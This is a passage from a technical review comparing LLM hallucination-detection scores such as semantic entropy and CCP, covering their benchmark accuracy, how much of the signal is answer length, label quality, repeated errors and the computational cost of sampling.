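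CCP is among the steadiest scores in the study and averages 0.67 over the four tasks. Semantic entropy averages about 0.55, less than the 0.62 from counting the tokens in the answer. On RAGTruth, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.42, which means it tended to be higher for faithful answers than for unfaithful ones.

Both families did best on short factual questions, the setting for which Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy. Even there, refusing the most uncertain questions helped only moderately. Agnimo and colleagues measured the benefit with the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 if the system refuses at random and 1 if it always refuses the worst answers first. On PreciseWikiQA the ratio was 0.35 for CCP and 0.31 for semantic entropy, and no score got above about 0.45, which is less than half of the improvement that a perfect ranking would give.

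The methods in the table were not tested quite as their developers described them. Agnimo and colleagues used LM-Polygraph, whose version of CCP compares bare tokens rather than pieces of a claim and multiplies the ratios over the whole answer rather than over one claim. RAGTruth's answers also come from an existing dataset, so a word in an answer may not be among the model's ten most probable candidates. In that case, the ratio at that position describes a word that the answer does not contain. Agnimo and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

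The paper's version of semantic entropy is also poorly suited to long answers. It weights each sample by its full probability, according to the formula in the appendix, without the length adjustment that Farquhar and colleagues used. Two answers of 200 tokens can easily differ by 10 in log-probability, which leaves the less probable one with about 0.00005 of the total weight. The entropy is then close to zero even if the two answers contradict each other. Long answers also rarely entail one another, so the low scores on RAGTruth and LongWiki are weak evidence about versions that score single claims.

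The formula may also matter on short answers. On PreciseWikiQA, the number of meanings had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for all three models, although both scores come from the same clusters. The difference was large for Llama 2 13B (0.70 against 0.59). The 46 scores did not include the discrete version of semantic entropy, which weights all samples equally.

### How much of the signal is length

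Longer answers in RAGTruth contain more errors, partly because annotators have more text in which to find them. For Llama 2 13B, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Length alone reached an AUROC of 0.75 on these answers, higher than any of the 46 scores.

Answer length affects CCP and the probability of the answer because both are products over tokens. Each additional token can lower them, so long answers score as more uncertain even if the model is equally confident at every position. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens removes this effect. For Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, averaging lowered the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.35, although the token probabilities were the same.

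As a further check, Agnimo and colleagues divided the answers by length into five groups. Within these groups, length was almost uninformative, with a mean AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57. The AUROC of CCP and of the answer's probability stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 for Mistral 7B but fell to around chance or below for both Llama models. On RAGTruth, these two scores therefore helped identify Mistral's errors even among answers of similar length, but for the Llama models they seem to have measured little besides length.

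CCP's highest score in the study was 0.85, for Llama 2 13B on questions about invented things. This result needs the same caution because answer length scored 0.87. A model that rejects the premise probably writes less than one that invents a description. The researchers could not repeat the length check on this task because too many answers ended at the generation limit.

On PreciseWikiQA, CCP beats length more clearly, scoring 0.72 against 0.61, but it beats the plain probability of the answer by only 0.01. CCP and plain probability also rank the answers similarly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 averaged over all models and tasks. Comparing the meanings of alternative tokens therefore changed the ranking less than one might expect from the theory. The full method could differ more, because an NLI model has little context when it sees isolated tokens. In the biography experiments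 of Fadeeva and colleagues, CCP beat the plain probability of a claim by 0.04 to 0.07.

### Whether a good score stays good elsewhere

Agnimo and colleagues tested whether a user can pick the best detector from a published table and apply it to another task. They used Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

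When the model stayed the same and the task changed, the average tau was between 0.09 and 0.13. At that level, a score that beats another on one task beats it on a second task only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. The order of the scores changed less when the model changed and the task stayed the same. Tau was then 0.71 on LongWiki and 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, though only 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal.

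*OpenHalDet* supports the same conclusion with newer models. Li and colleagues ran its 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four Llama and Qwen models for the full evaluation and models of about 70 billion parameters for selected experiments. The datasets cover ordinary questions, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. How well a detector worked depended on the type of task and the model. Access to a model's internal states raised the best achievable accuracy but did not reliably improve results.

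Two smaller studies report stronger reversals, but their evidence is weak. Mittal and Mittal tested four detectors on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, both stored at 4-bit precision. With five samples per question, semantic entropy had the lowest AUROC on Llama (0.69) and the highest on Qwen (0.89). They conclude that the ranking inverts between the models. But the confidence intervals overlap heavily, and two random orderings of four detectors would disagree at least this strongly one time in six.

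*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detection methods on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy and two other methods gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. The best method, which asked the model to evaluate its own answer, had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.64 for a score based on agreement among five samples. The study covers only 600 answers from three domains, and the hallucination rate varied by a factor of 37 across domains.

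Such a difference can distort any figure that pools the domains. Suppose a score is slightly higher for false answers within every domain, but is generally low in the domain with the most errors. Most comparisons between a false and a correct answer then pair answers from different domains, and the pooled AUROC can fall below 0.5. This could explain the reversal that Cherif reports, and that reversal is not a good reason to reverse the score in another setting.

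### Labels, classifiers and other causes of disagreement

Tests also disagree because they measure different things. In LongWiki, each answer gets a precision, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and a recall, the number of supported claims divided by 32 and capped at 1. An answer counts as an error if the harmonic mean of the two is below 0.5. An answer with ten claims, all of them correct, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.31, so its harmonic mean is 0.48 and it counts as an error.

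Llama 2 13B had a higher share of supported claims than Llama 2 7B (42% against 37%), but it made fewer claims per answer (about 19 against 35). As a result, 86% of its answers counted as errors, compared with 74% for the smaller model. A detector that recognised false claims perfectly would still get a mediocre AUROC on such labels.

RAGTruth counts even true statements as errors if the supplied document does not support them. If the model learned such a fact in training, it may repeat the fact in every sample and give it a high probability. Agreement among samples is then a sign that the model learned the fact in training, even though the document does not support it.

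Replacing the judge changes individual labels more than it changes the ranking of detectors. Agnimo and colleagues had a second LLM, Qwen2.5 72B, relabel the three tasks that rely on an automatic judge. The rankings by AUROC were almost the same, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.995. On Mistral's long answers, however, the two judges agreed only 72% of the time on whether an answer was an error. Either judge is probably adequate for comparing detectors, but the absolute error rates are much less certain.

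Simpler labelling methods can make a test unreliable. Mittal and Mittal also ran their detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They labelled each answer by a standard procedure, its word overlap with the listed correct and incorrect options. All four detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59. Mittal and Mittal blame the labels, not the detectors, because the procedure rated about 60% of the answers as correct, while published results for models of this size are below 30%.

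The same plausibility check raises doubts about their main experiment. The models answered only 6% and 2.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly when graded by exact match or sufficient word overlap. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, LLaMA 13B answered about 62% of TriviaQA questions correctly. Smaller models should do worse, but the gap is so wide that the grading procedure may have rejected many correct answers because of their wording. If so, the AUROCs partly measure whether an answer is short enough to match.

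The use of the NLI model matters as well as its quality. The degree score of Lin and colleagues can measure similarity by the entailment probability or by the absence of contradiction. Agnimo and colleagues tried both on the same samples with the same classifier:

| Basis of the degree score | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Absence of contradiction | 0.69 | 0.65 |

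Two short answers that do not entail each other usually give different facts. Long answers may fail to entail each other just because they cover different topics, so contradiction is the better sign that they disagree. Bouchard and colleagues found a similar pattern in their science and geography texts, where entailment worked best for single claims and contradiction for whole answers.

### Errors that the model repeats

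Poor labels may explain only part of the near-chance results on TruthfulQA, because a model that has learned a misconception can repeat it in every sample.

Semantic entropy is zero for any answer that the model always repeats with the same meaning, whether the answer is true or false. CCP has the same limit because it also relies on the model's own probabilities. If the written word has a probability of 0.97 and the only alternative, at 0.03, contradicts it, the CCP ratio is 0.97 whether the written word is true or false. Drawing more samples or using a better NLI model only makes the estimate of the model's uncertainty more accurate.

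An entropy score can have a respectable AUROC and still miss many of the errors that a model repeats in every sample. Suppose a model gives the same answer in every sample for 30% of the questions it gets wrong and 80% of those it gets right, and that every wrong answer with some variation has higher entropy than every correct one. The AUROC is then 0.82, counting ties as half, but no threshold can catch the 30% of errors that don't vary without also flagging every correct answer.

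Repeated errors need not come from misconceptions in the training data. A model can also make an arbitrary mistake and then treat it as given for the rest of the answer. Chakrabarti argues that scores based on the model's own probabilities are blind to much of what follows such a mistake. His argument compares the model with a stronger one, which he calls an oracle. If p_M and p_O are the probabilities that the two models assign to a possible next token x, their disagreement about that token is

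$$\delta(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_O(x)$$

With tokens drawn from the first model's distribution, the mean squared disagreement splits into two parts:

$$E[\delta^2] = \left(H(p_M, p_O) - H(p_M)\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

H(p_M, p_O) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the stronger model assigns low probability to the tokens the first model favors, and H(p_M) is the first model's own entropy. Subtracting H(p_M) from H(p_M, p_O) gives the average disagreement between the two models. The variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much that disagreement differs from token to token. Of these quantities, only H(p_M) can be computed without the stronger model.

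For example, suppose a model gives one continuation a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Its entropy is 0.33. If the stronger model gives the same probabilities, the two models do not disagree. If it gives 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the average disagreement is 1.76 and the variance 1.74, but the first model's entropy is still 0.33.

This shows that entropy does not determine whether a better model would disagree, but it may still be a useful clue if entropy and disagreement usually rise together. In Chakrabarti's measurements on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, both rise at the first unsupported claim in an answer. Entropy then falls by half within one token, while disagreement takes three to five. The model has returned to writing predictable text, but that text now builds on a false statement.

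This fits his finding, mentioned earlier, that semantic entropy drops after the first of several consecutive unsupported claims. The table lists the figures for each model.

| Model | Mean entropy, first claim | Mean entropy, following claims | Following claims per first claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 3.0 |
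| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 2.2 |

A fixed threshold will therefore miss more of the unsupported claims that follow a first one. Larger models make fewer of these later claims for each first one, but an unsupported claim also has a greater effect on whether the next claim is unsupported. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, compared with 1.71 times in the 8B model.

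"Blind" is too strong a word for this result, though, because the entropy of the claims that follow is not zero and the comparison has no figures for supported claims. If supported claims have an average entropy of 0.05, semantic entropy still separates true from false quite well, but at 0.17 it does not separate them at all in the 8B model. An AUROC for claims at each position would show how well it separates them.

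Sampling whole new answers might reveal some of these errors. A new biography does not contain the earlier mistake unless the model repeats it, so it may contradict the statements that depend on that mistake. SelfCheckGPT and LUQ use such samples, whereas a procedure that asks new questions after the existing text keeps the mistake in the prompt. Chakrabarti's figures cover only semantic entropy, so they do not show whether the other methods do better.

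### The reply that only confabulations count

Farquhar and colleagues have an answer to these criticisms. They claim to detect only confabulations, so missing an error that the model repeats in every sample does not contradict their claim.

The reply describes the method fairly and explains part of the low results. The tests above all counted any false or unsupported answer as an error and did not label confabulations separately, so they do not measure how well semantic entropy finds the errors it targets. A direct test would first have to establish which wrong answers change between samples. It would need a separate set of samples for this, because otherwise the confabulation labels and the detector would be based on the same evidence and would agree almost automatically.

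But the reply may not explain all the weak results. Repeated errors can bring an AUROC below 0.5, because they get a lower entropy than every correct answer whose samples vary. They may therefore explain part of the 0.42 on RAGTruth, but the length of the answers and the formula are likely causes too. The reply is also of little help to users, who need to know whether an answer is true and cannot tell from a low entropy whether it is correct or a repeated error. For them, the share of errors that are repeated is as important as the detector's accuracy on the rest, and that share varies by model and subject.

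### Choosing and checking a score

Both families of scores help flag false answers to short factual questions. When only text is available, Agnimo and colleagues suggest trying graph scores based on contradiction, both for short answers and for judging the quality of long ones. When token probabilities are available, they recommend the plain probability of the answer as a strong baseline and consider CCP competitive on short answers and invented premises. For checking whether an answer is faithful to a supplied document, comparing the two is the more obvious choice, since AlignScore reached 0.71 on RAGTruth while semantic entropy and LUQ scored below 0.5.

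These recommendations are starting points for a local test, because rankings of methods transfer poorly between tasks. The test needs a few hundred answers from the actual model and task, with hand-checked labels. It should include answer length and plain probability as baselines, because a method that does not beat them adds computation without adding information.

The test should also report the error rate among the answers with the lowest scores. If 20 of 200 answers with zero entropy are wrong, about 10% of the answers that the detector ranks as safest are false, and a stricter threshold cannot reduce that figure. Reducing it requires outside evidence, such as a document, a database or a model with different knowledge. It is therefore worth checking answers with high scores, and also those with low scores where an error would be serious.

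The case for a local test is even stronger with current systems, because the AUROCs here come from models with at most 13 billion parameters. None comes from a large reasoning model, which writes a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. Such a model may make fewer errors, but if its samples also agree more often, a larger share of the remaining errors could be repeated across samples. The results from small models cannot show which effect is larger.

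## What the methods cost at inference

A detector adds work to every answer it checks, including the correct ones. The usual measure is overhead, the extra computation or time relative to generating the main answer alone. A method that doubles the total time has an overhead of 100%. For CCP alone, published overheads range from 3% to 221%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the output length and setup, so this section starts by counting the operations each method requires.

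### Counting the work

Most of the computation consists of generating extra tokens with an LLM and comparing pairs of texts with an NLI model. The extra tokens may be further answers, lists of claims or questions about those claims.

Semantic entropy with ten samples requires generating ten answers besides the main one, each about as long. Grouping them takes 9 to 45 comparisons, each in both directions, so the NLI model runs 18 to 90 times.

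SelfCheckGPT runs the NLI model once for each combination of sentence and sample, so an answer of 11 sentences with ten samples needs 110 runs. The original experiments used 20 samples, which doubles both the generation and the NLI runs. To check claims instead of sentences, an LLM must first write out the claims, and the NLI model then runs once for each combination of claim and sample.

The question-based version of semantic entropy needs 18 short answers per claim, three for each of six questions. Grouping the three answers and the claim takes up to 12 NLI runs per question, or 72 per claim. For the 150 claims in the test by Farquhar and colleagues, this comes to 900 questions and 2,700 answers.

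CCP needs no further answers, but it makes up to ten comparisons for every content word (any word that is not a function word). It also runs a beam search for word fragments and uses LLM calls to extract the claims and match them to words.

The table below applies these counts to a ten-token answer, a 256-token biography and an 8,000-token reasoning trace. The GPT-3 biographies in Manakul and colleagues' study had about one sentence per 23 tokens, and the Mistral 7B biographies in Fadeeva and colleagues' study averaged 38 claims. The table therefore treats the biography as 11 sentences and 38 claims, and assumes it has 100 content words. At the same rates, the trace would have about 350 sentences, 1,200 claims and 3,100 content words. The ten-token answer is a single claim with four content words and needs no claim extraction.

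The remaining assumptions are rough: 10 tokens to write out a claim, 10 to list its words, 15 for a question, 5 for a short answer, and one extra token per candidate in the beam search.

| Method | 10-token answer | 256-token biography | 8,000-token trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 100 tokens, 90 NLI runs | 2,560 tokens, 90 runs | 80,000 tokens, 90 runs |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI, ten samples | 100 tokens, 10 runs | 2,560 tokens, 110 runs | 80,000 tokens, 3,500 runs |
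| Claims compared with ten samples | 100 tokens, 10 runs | 2,940 tokens, 380 runs | 92,000 tokens, 12,000 runs |
| Questions for each claim | 180 tokens, 72 runs | 7,200 tokens, 2,700 runs | 228,000 tokens, 86,000 runs |
| CCP | 40 tokens, 40 runs | 1,760 tokens, 1,000 runs | 55,000 tokens, 31,000 runs |
| Semantic Token Clustering | None | None | None |

Ten samples use ten times as many tokens as the main answer, whatever its length. That is a trivial number of tokens for a short answer but a large one for a reasoning trace.

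The question-based procedure has the highest figure in every column, but its figures depend on how many tokens each claim takes up. The biographies in the test by Farquhar and colleagues had about one claim per 15 tokens, compared with one per 7 in the Mistral biographies. At the lower rate, a 256-token biography has 17 claims and needs about 3,200 extra tokens instead of 7,200.

CCP's token counts are the least certain. Of the 1,760 tokens for a biography, 1,000 come from the beam search, but the true number for that step may be much lower because many candidates are already whole words. Extracting and matching claims takes the other 760 tokens, which alone is about three times the length of the biography.

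The NLI runs also differ in how much text they process. CCP compares fragments of a claim, often fewer than 20 tokens in total, whereas SelfCheckGPT uses a whole sample as the premise. For a reasoning trace, that premise would be 8,000 tokens long, far longer than the sentence pairs NLI models are trained on. A semantic entropy score for a trace would probably compare only the final answers. These comparisons would take little compute, but the model would still have to generate all ten traces.

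### Measured times on short answers

Cao and colleagues timed 15 uncertainty scores on the short-answer questions they used to test Semantic Token Clustering (STC). For the sampling methods, they drew five extra answers, not ten. The table gives the running-time overhead, averaged over the six models. Predictive entropy uses the sampled answers and their probabilities but no NLI model, so its overhead shows how much time sampling adds without the comparisons.

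| Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 290% | 406% | 315% |
| Predictive entropy | 274% | 387% | 300% |
| CCP | 104% | 180% | 124% |
| P(True) | 11% | 30% | 11% |
| STC | 1.6% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Perplexity | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

Sampling accounts for about 95% of semantic entropy's overhead and the NLI model for about 5%, so a faster NLI model would hardly shorten the running time in this setup. With ten samples instead of five, the NLI model's share would probably be higher, because the number of answers would double while the maximum number of NLI runs would rise from 20 to 90.

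The absolute times are small. Llama 2 7B took roughly 570 seconds to answer the 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, or 0.16 seconds per question. Semantic entropy added 1,421 seconds, or 0.39 seconds per question, of which sampling took 0.38. CCP added 0.10 seconds per question and STC less than 0.001.

The hardware favoured the slower methods because Cao and colleagues ran methods that need a graphics processor (GPU) on a machine with eight Nvidia A100 cards, and ran STC on a machine without a GPU.

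*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, by Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), provides a second set of measurements. Their method also measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning, but it groups the answers by embedding similarity instead of entailment. They timed it with Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, alongside two other methods that use the same samples.

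| Method | Sampling | Further processing | Total | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no detector | – | – | 0.86 s | 9.3 GB |
| DDCRP-CP | 4.21 s | 0.68 s | 4.89 s | 11.6 GB |
| Conformal Abstention Policy | 4.21 s | 0.95 s | 5.16 s | 12.0 GB |
| Adaptive conformal semantic entropy | 4.21 s | 1.26 s | 5.47 s | 12.3 GB |

Sampling again takes most of the time, 77 to 86% of the total. The full method takes 6.4 times as long as generating a single answer. This total doesn't include a separate main answer, because the method returns one of its samples. Generating a main answer separately at low temperature would add 0.86 seconds.

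The further processing takes a larger share here than the NLI model did in the tests by Cao and colleagues, even though comparing embeddings is simple. Karimi and colleagues report using a workstation with a single consumer graphics card, so the difference may come from the hardware or the software. In their formula, the amount of computation for this processing depends on the number of samples and the size of the embeddings but not on the size of the LLM. Sampling should therefore take an even larger share with a larger LLM.

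Karimi and colleagues also had to set their threshold once, using 1,200 questions with known answers. This requires 12,000 sampled responses, which takes a little under two hours at the measured speed. Any method with a tuned threshold needs a similar step for each new model or type of question, though a method that uses only the main answer has to generate far less text.

### Why the reported overheads for CCP differ

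Fadeeva and colleagues call CCP computationally efficient, while Cao and colleagues consider its overhead high and report that STC reduces it by 98% on average. Both claims are based on measurements, but the setups have little in common.

Fadeeva and colleagues timed Mistral 7B on 100 English biographies, using two V100 cards. Generating the text and computing plain claim probabilities took 18.5 seconds. With CCP and the standard 350-million-parameter NLI model, the total was 20.1 seconds, which they report as an 8% increase. With a 22-million-parameter NLI model, it was 19.1 seconds, 3% above the baseline. This 0.6-second difference is within the stated margin of 0.8 seconds, so the test cannot distinguish it from no overhead.

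The paper does not state whether 18.5 seconds is the time for one biography or for all 100. One biography is more likely, because CCP needs about 1,000 NLI runs per biography. If the extra 1.6 seconds covered all 100, the NLI model would have completed over 60,000 runs per second, which is implausible for a model of this size on two V100 cards.

In the tests by Cao and colleagues, CCP's overhead ranged from 62%, for Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, to 221%, for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. Even the lowest is more than seven times the 8% from the biographies. Semantic entropy's overhead was much higher, from 187% to 480%, although Cao and colleagues put both methods in the same "high" category.

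A ten-token answer needs about 40 NLI runs and a 256-token biography about 1,000, which is roughly four per token in both cases. If every run and every token took the same time in both setups, the relative overhead would be the same too, so the cost model does not support attributing the gap to output length.

A difference in speeds is the more likely explanation, though neither paper isolates the cause. If a typical answer to the Natural Questions has five tokens and needs 20 NLI runs, then Llama 2 7B took about 32 milliseconds per token, compared with 72 for Mistral 7B on the biographies. Generation, the baseline for CCP's relative cost, was therefore about twice as fast. Each NLI run took about 5 milliseconds, compared with 1.6 on the biographies. Together, these two differences would account for the gap between 8% and 62%.

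Slower NLI runs are plausible for short answers because a GPU works efficiently when it processes many inputs at once. A biography requires 1,000 comparisons but a short answer only a few dozen, so the time for starting each batch matters more. The two implementations may also have completed word fragments differently, since Fadeeva and colleagues do not specify whether their timing includes the beam search.

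In Cao and colleagues' results, the percentage overhead depends heavily on the speed of the main model. For Llama 2 7B, CCP took less than half as long per question on TriviaQA as on Natural Questions (0.045 against 0.098 seconds), but its overhead was higher (171% against 62%) because the model also generated its main answers far faster on TriviaQA.

CCP's relative overhead also falls as the LLM gets larger. Within the Qwen2.5 family, its overhead on Natural Questions was 133% for the model with 3 billion parameters and 66% for the one with 14 billion, because the NLI model does the same amount of work in both cases while the larger LLM takes longer to answer. Semantic entropy's overhead fell only from 324% to 289%, because the LLM itself generates the samples. For LLMs much larger than those tested, CCP's NLI runs should therefore add little to the time needed for the main answer, while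 generating ten samples would still add substantially to it.

Fadeeva and colleagues excluded the time for extracting claims and matching them to words, a step that short answers do not need. The 8% therefore applies to CCP on a biography whose claims are already available. Under the cost model, writing out the claims and their words takes an estimated 760 tokens for a 256-token biography. If the same LLM generated these tokens one at a time at the same speed, this step alone would add about 300% overhead.

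That estimate is rough, and the step can be much faster and cheaper. The matching requests for different claims are independent, so they can run in parallel, and Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that a much smaller specialised model could split the text. They used OpenAI's models and spent $40 in total on about 400 English biographies, or 10 cents each. Most of that went on splitting and matching claims. Dentan and colleagues avoided this expense by using sentence fragments as claims, which can be cut out without an LLM.

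CCP can add very little time when the text is long, the claims have already been extracted and the LLM is slow compared with the NLI model. On short answers from small, fast models, it can take longer than generating the answer. Neither paper measures the overhead of the complete procedure, including claim extraction, on long text.

### Computation and waiting time

The time a user waits for an answer can differ considerably from the total computation the operator pays for. This is because an LLM has to generate the tokens of an answer one at a time, whereas an NLI model processes both of its texts at once.

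The computation for one token is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters, so an NLI model with 350 million parameters needs about one twentieth as much computation per token as an LLM with 7 billion. If two short answers and their question add up to 40 tokens, comparing them takes about as much computation as two tokens of the LLM. Ninety comparisons then take as much as 180 LLM tokens, more than the 100 tokens in the ten sampled answers. The comparisons still finish quickly because the GPU can process them together. Sampling can therefore account for most of the waiting time for short answers even when the comparisons take more computation.

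The samples can also be generated in parallel as soon as the user submits the prompt, because they don't depend on each other or on the main answer. With enough free capacity, the user waits only a little longer than the slowest sample takes. The measured times suggest that the samples ran partly in parallel. Ten samples took 4.9 times as long as one answer in the test by Karimi and colleagues, and five samples took 1.8 to 4.6 times as long in the test by Cao and colleagues.

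Parallel sampling does not reduce the number of tokens. For a reasoning trace, the model still has to generate 80,000, and a customer who pays by the token pays for all of them. On a fully loaded server, the samples take capacity from other users. If generation is the bottleneck, drawing ten samples per question cuts the number of questions the same hardware can handle to about one eleventh.

The question-based procedure is harder to speed up in this way because each stage depends on the output of the one before. Claims can be processed in parallel, but each still has to go through all the stages one after another.

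An LLM has to process the whole prompt before it generates its first token. With prompt caching, the program stores the intermediate results and reuses them for every sample with the same prompt. How much this saves depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. Suppose a model summarises a 5,000-token document in 200 tokens. Without a cache, ten samples require it to process 50,000 prompt tokens and generate 2,000 new ones. If the cache already holds the document from the main answer, the model only has to generate the 2,000 new tokens. For ten samples of a 100-token mathematics problem with an 8,000-token trace, the cache saves 1,000 of 81,000 tokens.

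Caching matters most for the question-based procedure, where the prompt for each short answer includes the text that precedes the claim. A biography with 38 claims needs 684 short answers, with an average of 128 preceding tokens each, so without a cache the model would process about 88,000 prompt tokens. For the trace, the same calculation gives 86 million. With a cache, the model processes the preceding text once and then only the new questions. However, the cache takes up memory, which limits how many requests a GPU can handle at once.

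### When the cost is acceptable

Plain token probabilities cost almost nothing when they are available, so sampling has to find enough additional errors to justify its cost.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions at $0.001 each and gets 100 of them wrong. Ten samples per question add $10. If semantic entropy detects 60 of the errors and plain probability detects 50, with both flagging the same number of answers, each additional error costs $1 to detect. That is cheap if a person would otherwise act on a wrong medical or legal answer. If each answer is a long reasoning trace that costs $0.10, the ten samples add $1,000, and each additional error costs $100 to detect.

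On reasoning tasks, the additional benefit of sampling can be close to zero. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence scores on nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. One score, self-consistency, measured confidence by sampling five complete solutions. Another was the probability of the single main response, which needs no extra generation.

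| Task | AUROC, five samples | AUROC, probability of the response |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (basic mathematics) | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| MATH (advanced mathematics) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic, mathematics and common sense) | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Sampling five more solutions did not improve the ranking of answers on either mathematics dataset. Li and colleagues explain that wrong solutions to these problems tend to be longer, which lowers their probability. On BIG-Bench Hard, where the lengths were more balanced, sampling was clearly better. Whether sampling is worth the extra tokens therefore depends on the task, even when the price per token is the same.

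Sampling can also produce better calibrated confidence scores, a benefit that AUROC does not measure. If scores are well calibrated, answers given 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. On MATH, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 16 percentage points with five samples. It was 50 points when the confidence score was the probability of the response, which is close to zero for almost any long text. Sampling may therefore be worth the extra computation if people will read the score as a probability.

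For short factual answers with accessible token probabilities, methods that use a single answer seem the better choice, since STC and CCP ranked answers better than semantic entropy in the tests by Cao and colleagues and also require less computation. When a provider returns only text, sampling is the only option. Some providers return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers using GPT-4 and GPT-4o can see the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. This is enough for CCP's ten candidates, but completing word fragments may require further paid requests.

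The same review lists self-consistency as not cost-effective because it requires running the model many times. This is too strong as a general verdict, because generating ten extra answers of ten tokens each takes less computation than generating one ordinary paragraph. Karimi and colleagues consider the added computation justified where safety matters more than speed, such as in mental health support. Delay matters less when nobody is waiting for the answer, such as when a company checks a large set of generated product descriptions overnight. Total computation still matters there, and checking long texts can take many times as much computation as generating them.

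## Getting a similar score with fewer samples or a single pass

Sampling takes up most of the time needed to compute semantic entropy, so the obvious way to make it faster is to draw fewer samples. The original formulas work badly with very few samples because the discrete entropy can only be 0 or 0.69 with two samples and is always 0 with one. Newer methods extract more information from each sample, or train a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state.

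### Updating an estimate after each sample

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, estimate semantic entropy with Bayesian statistics. They start with an assumption (a prior) about how the model might divide its probability among the possible meanings, and revise it after each sample.

Suppose a question has exactly K possible meanings, and c_j of the N samples so far have meaning j. The revised belief about the probabilities b of the meanings is

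$$b \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha + c_1, \ldots, \alpha + c_K)$$

A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over lists of K probabilities that add up to one. The constant α sets the strength of the prior, and Ciosek and colleagues use 0.5. Every such list has an entropy, so a belief about the list implies a belief about the entropy. Its mean is

$$E[H] = \psi(K\alpha + N + 1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\,\psi(\alpha + c_j + 1)$$

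where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

With two possible meanings, the expected entropy is 0.39 before any sampling. If all samples agree, it is still 0.39 after one sample, then falls to 0.33 after two, 0.23 after five and 0.15 after ten. The discrete formula gives 0 in all four cases, although ten agreeing answers are much better evidence than two. The first sample does not change the expected entropy because it must have one of the two meanings, and that alone does not show how common the other is.

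Token probabilities make even the first sample informative. If the model gives the answer "The Danube" a probability of 0.9, the meaning of that answer has a probability of at least 0.9. If there are only two possible meanings, the entropy cannot exceed 0.33. A second wording with the same meaning and a probability of 0.05 raises the minimum to 0.95. Ciosek and colleagues rule out every list of probabilities for the meanings that violates these minimums and average the entropy over the rest.

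In practice the number of meanings is unknown. Ciosek and colleagues use 200 training questions per dataset to estimate how often each number occurs, and rule out any number smaller than the count of meanings already seen. They then average the entropy over the remaining numbers. This requires sampling answers to the training questions, but not knowing the correct answers.

The same calculation gives a variance, which measures how uncertain the entropy estimate still is. Sampling stops when the variance falls below a chosen limit. Questions with consistent, highly probable answers therefore need few samples, which leaves more for other questions. The paper prints the inequality for this stopping rule the wrong way round, but its explanation makes the intended direction clear.

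### How much the Bayesian estimate saves

Ciosek and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B, with 800 test questions from each of four datasets. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the 12 model-dataset pairs, with the same number of samples for every question. The weighted formula is the length-adjusted version from the *Nature* paper.

| Samples per question | Bayesian estimate | Weighted formula |
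|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The Bayesian estimate's advantage is large with one or two samples and small with nine. With five samples, it scores 0.781, close to the weighted formula's 0.785 with nine.

In the journal abstract, Ciosek and colleagues report that the method needs 53% of the samples (generated answers) used by Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC. In another version of the paper, the figure is 59% in the abstract, and the introduction gives the same result as a 41% reduction. At either figure, the method needs five or six samples to match the AUROC that Farquhar and colleagues reach with ten.

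The extra calculation adds very little computing time. Generating the answers for the experiments took over a week on one A100 GPU, while estimating the entropies took about 12 minutes without a GPU.

The experiments drew 100 samples for each training question, or 20,000 answers per model and dataset. If the prior needs all of them, the method saves computation only after 4,000 to 5,000 questions. Fewer samples per training question might be enough, but the paper doesn't test this.

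Stopping early also makes it harder to generate samples in parallel, because the program has to evaluate the existing answers before generating another. A user might therefore wait longer for five samples drawn one after another than for ten drawn at once. Drawing samples in small batches would be a compromise.

The saving may also be smaller on long answers. The probability of an exact wording shrinks with its length, so the minimums that help a lot on short answers are close to zero for a paragraph, and the estimate depends almost entirely on counting meanings.

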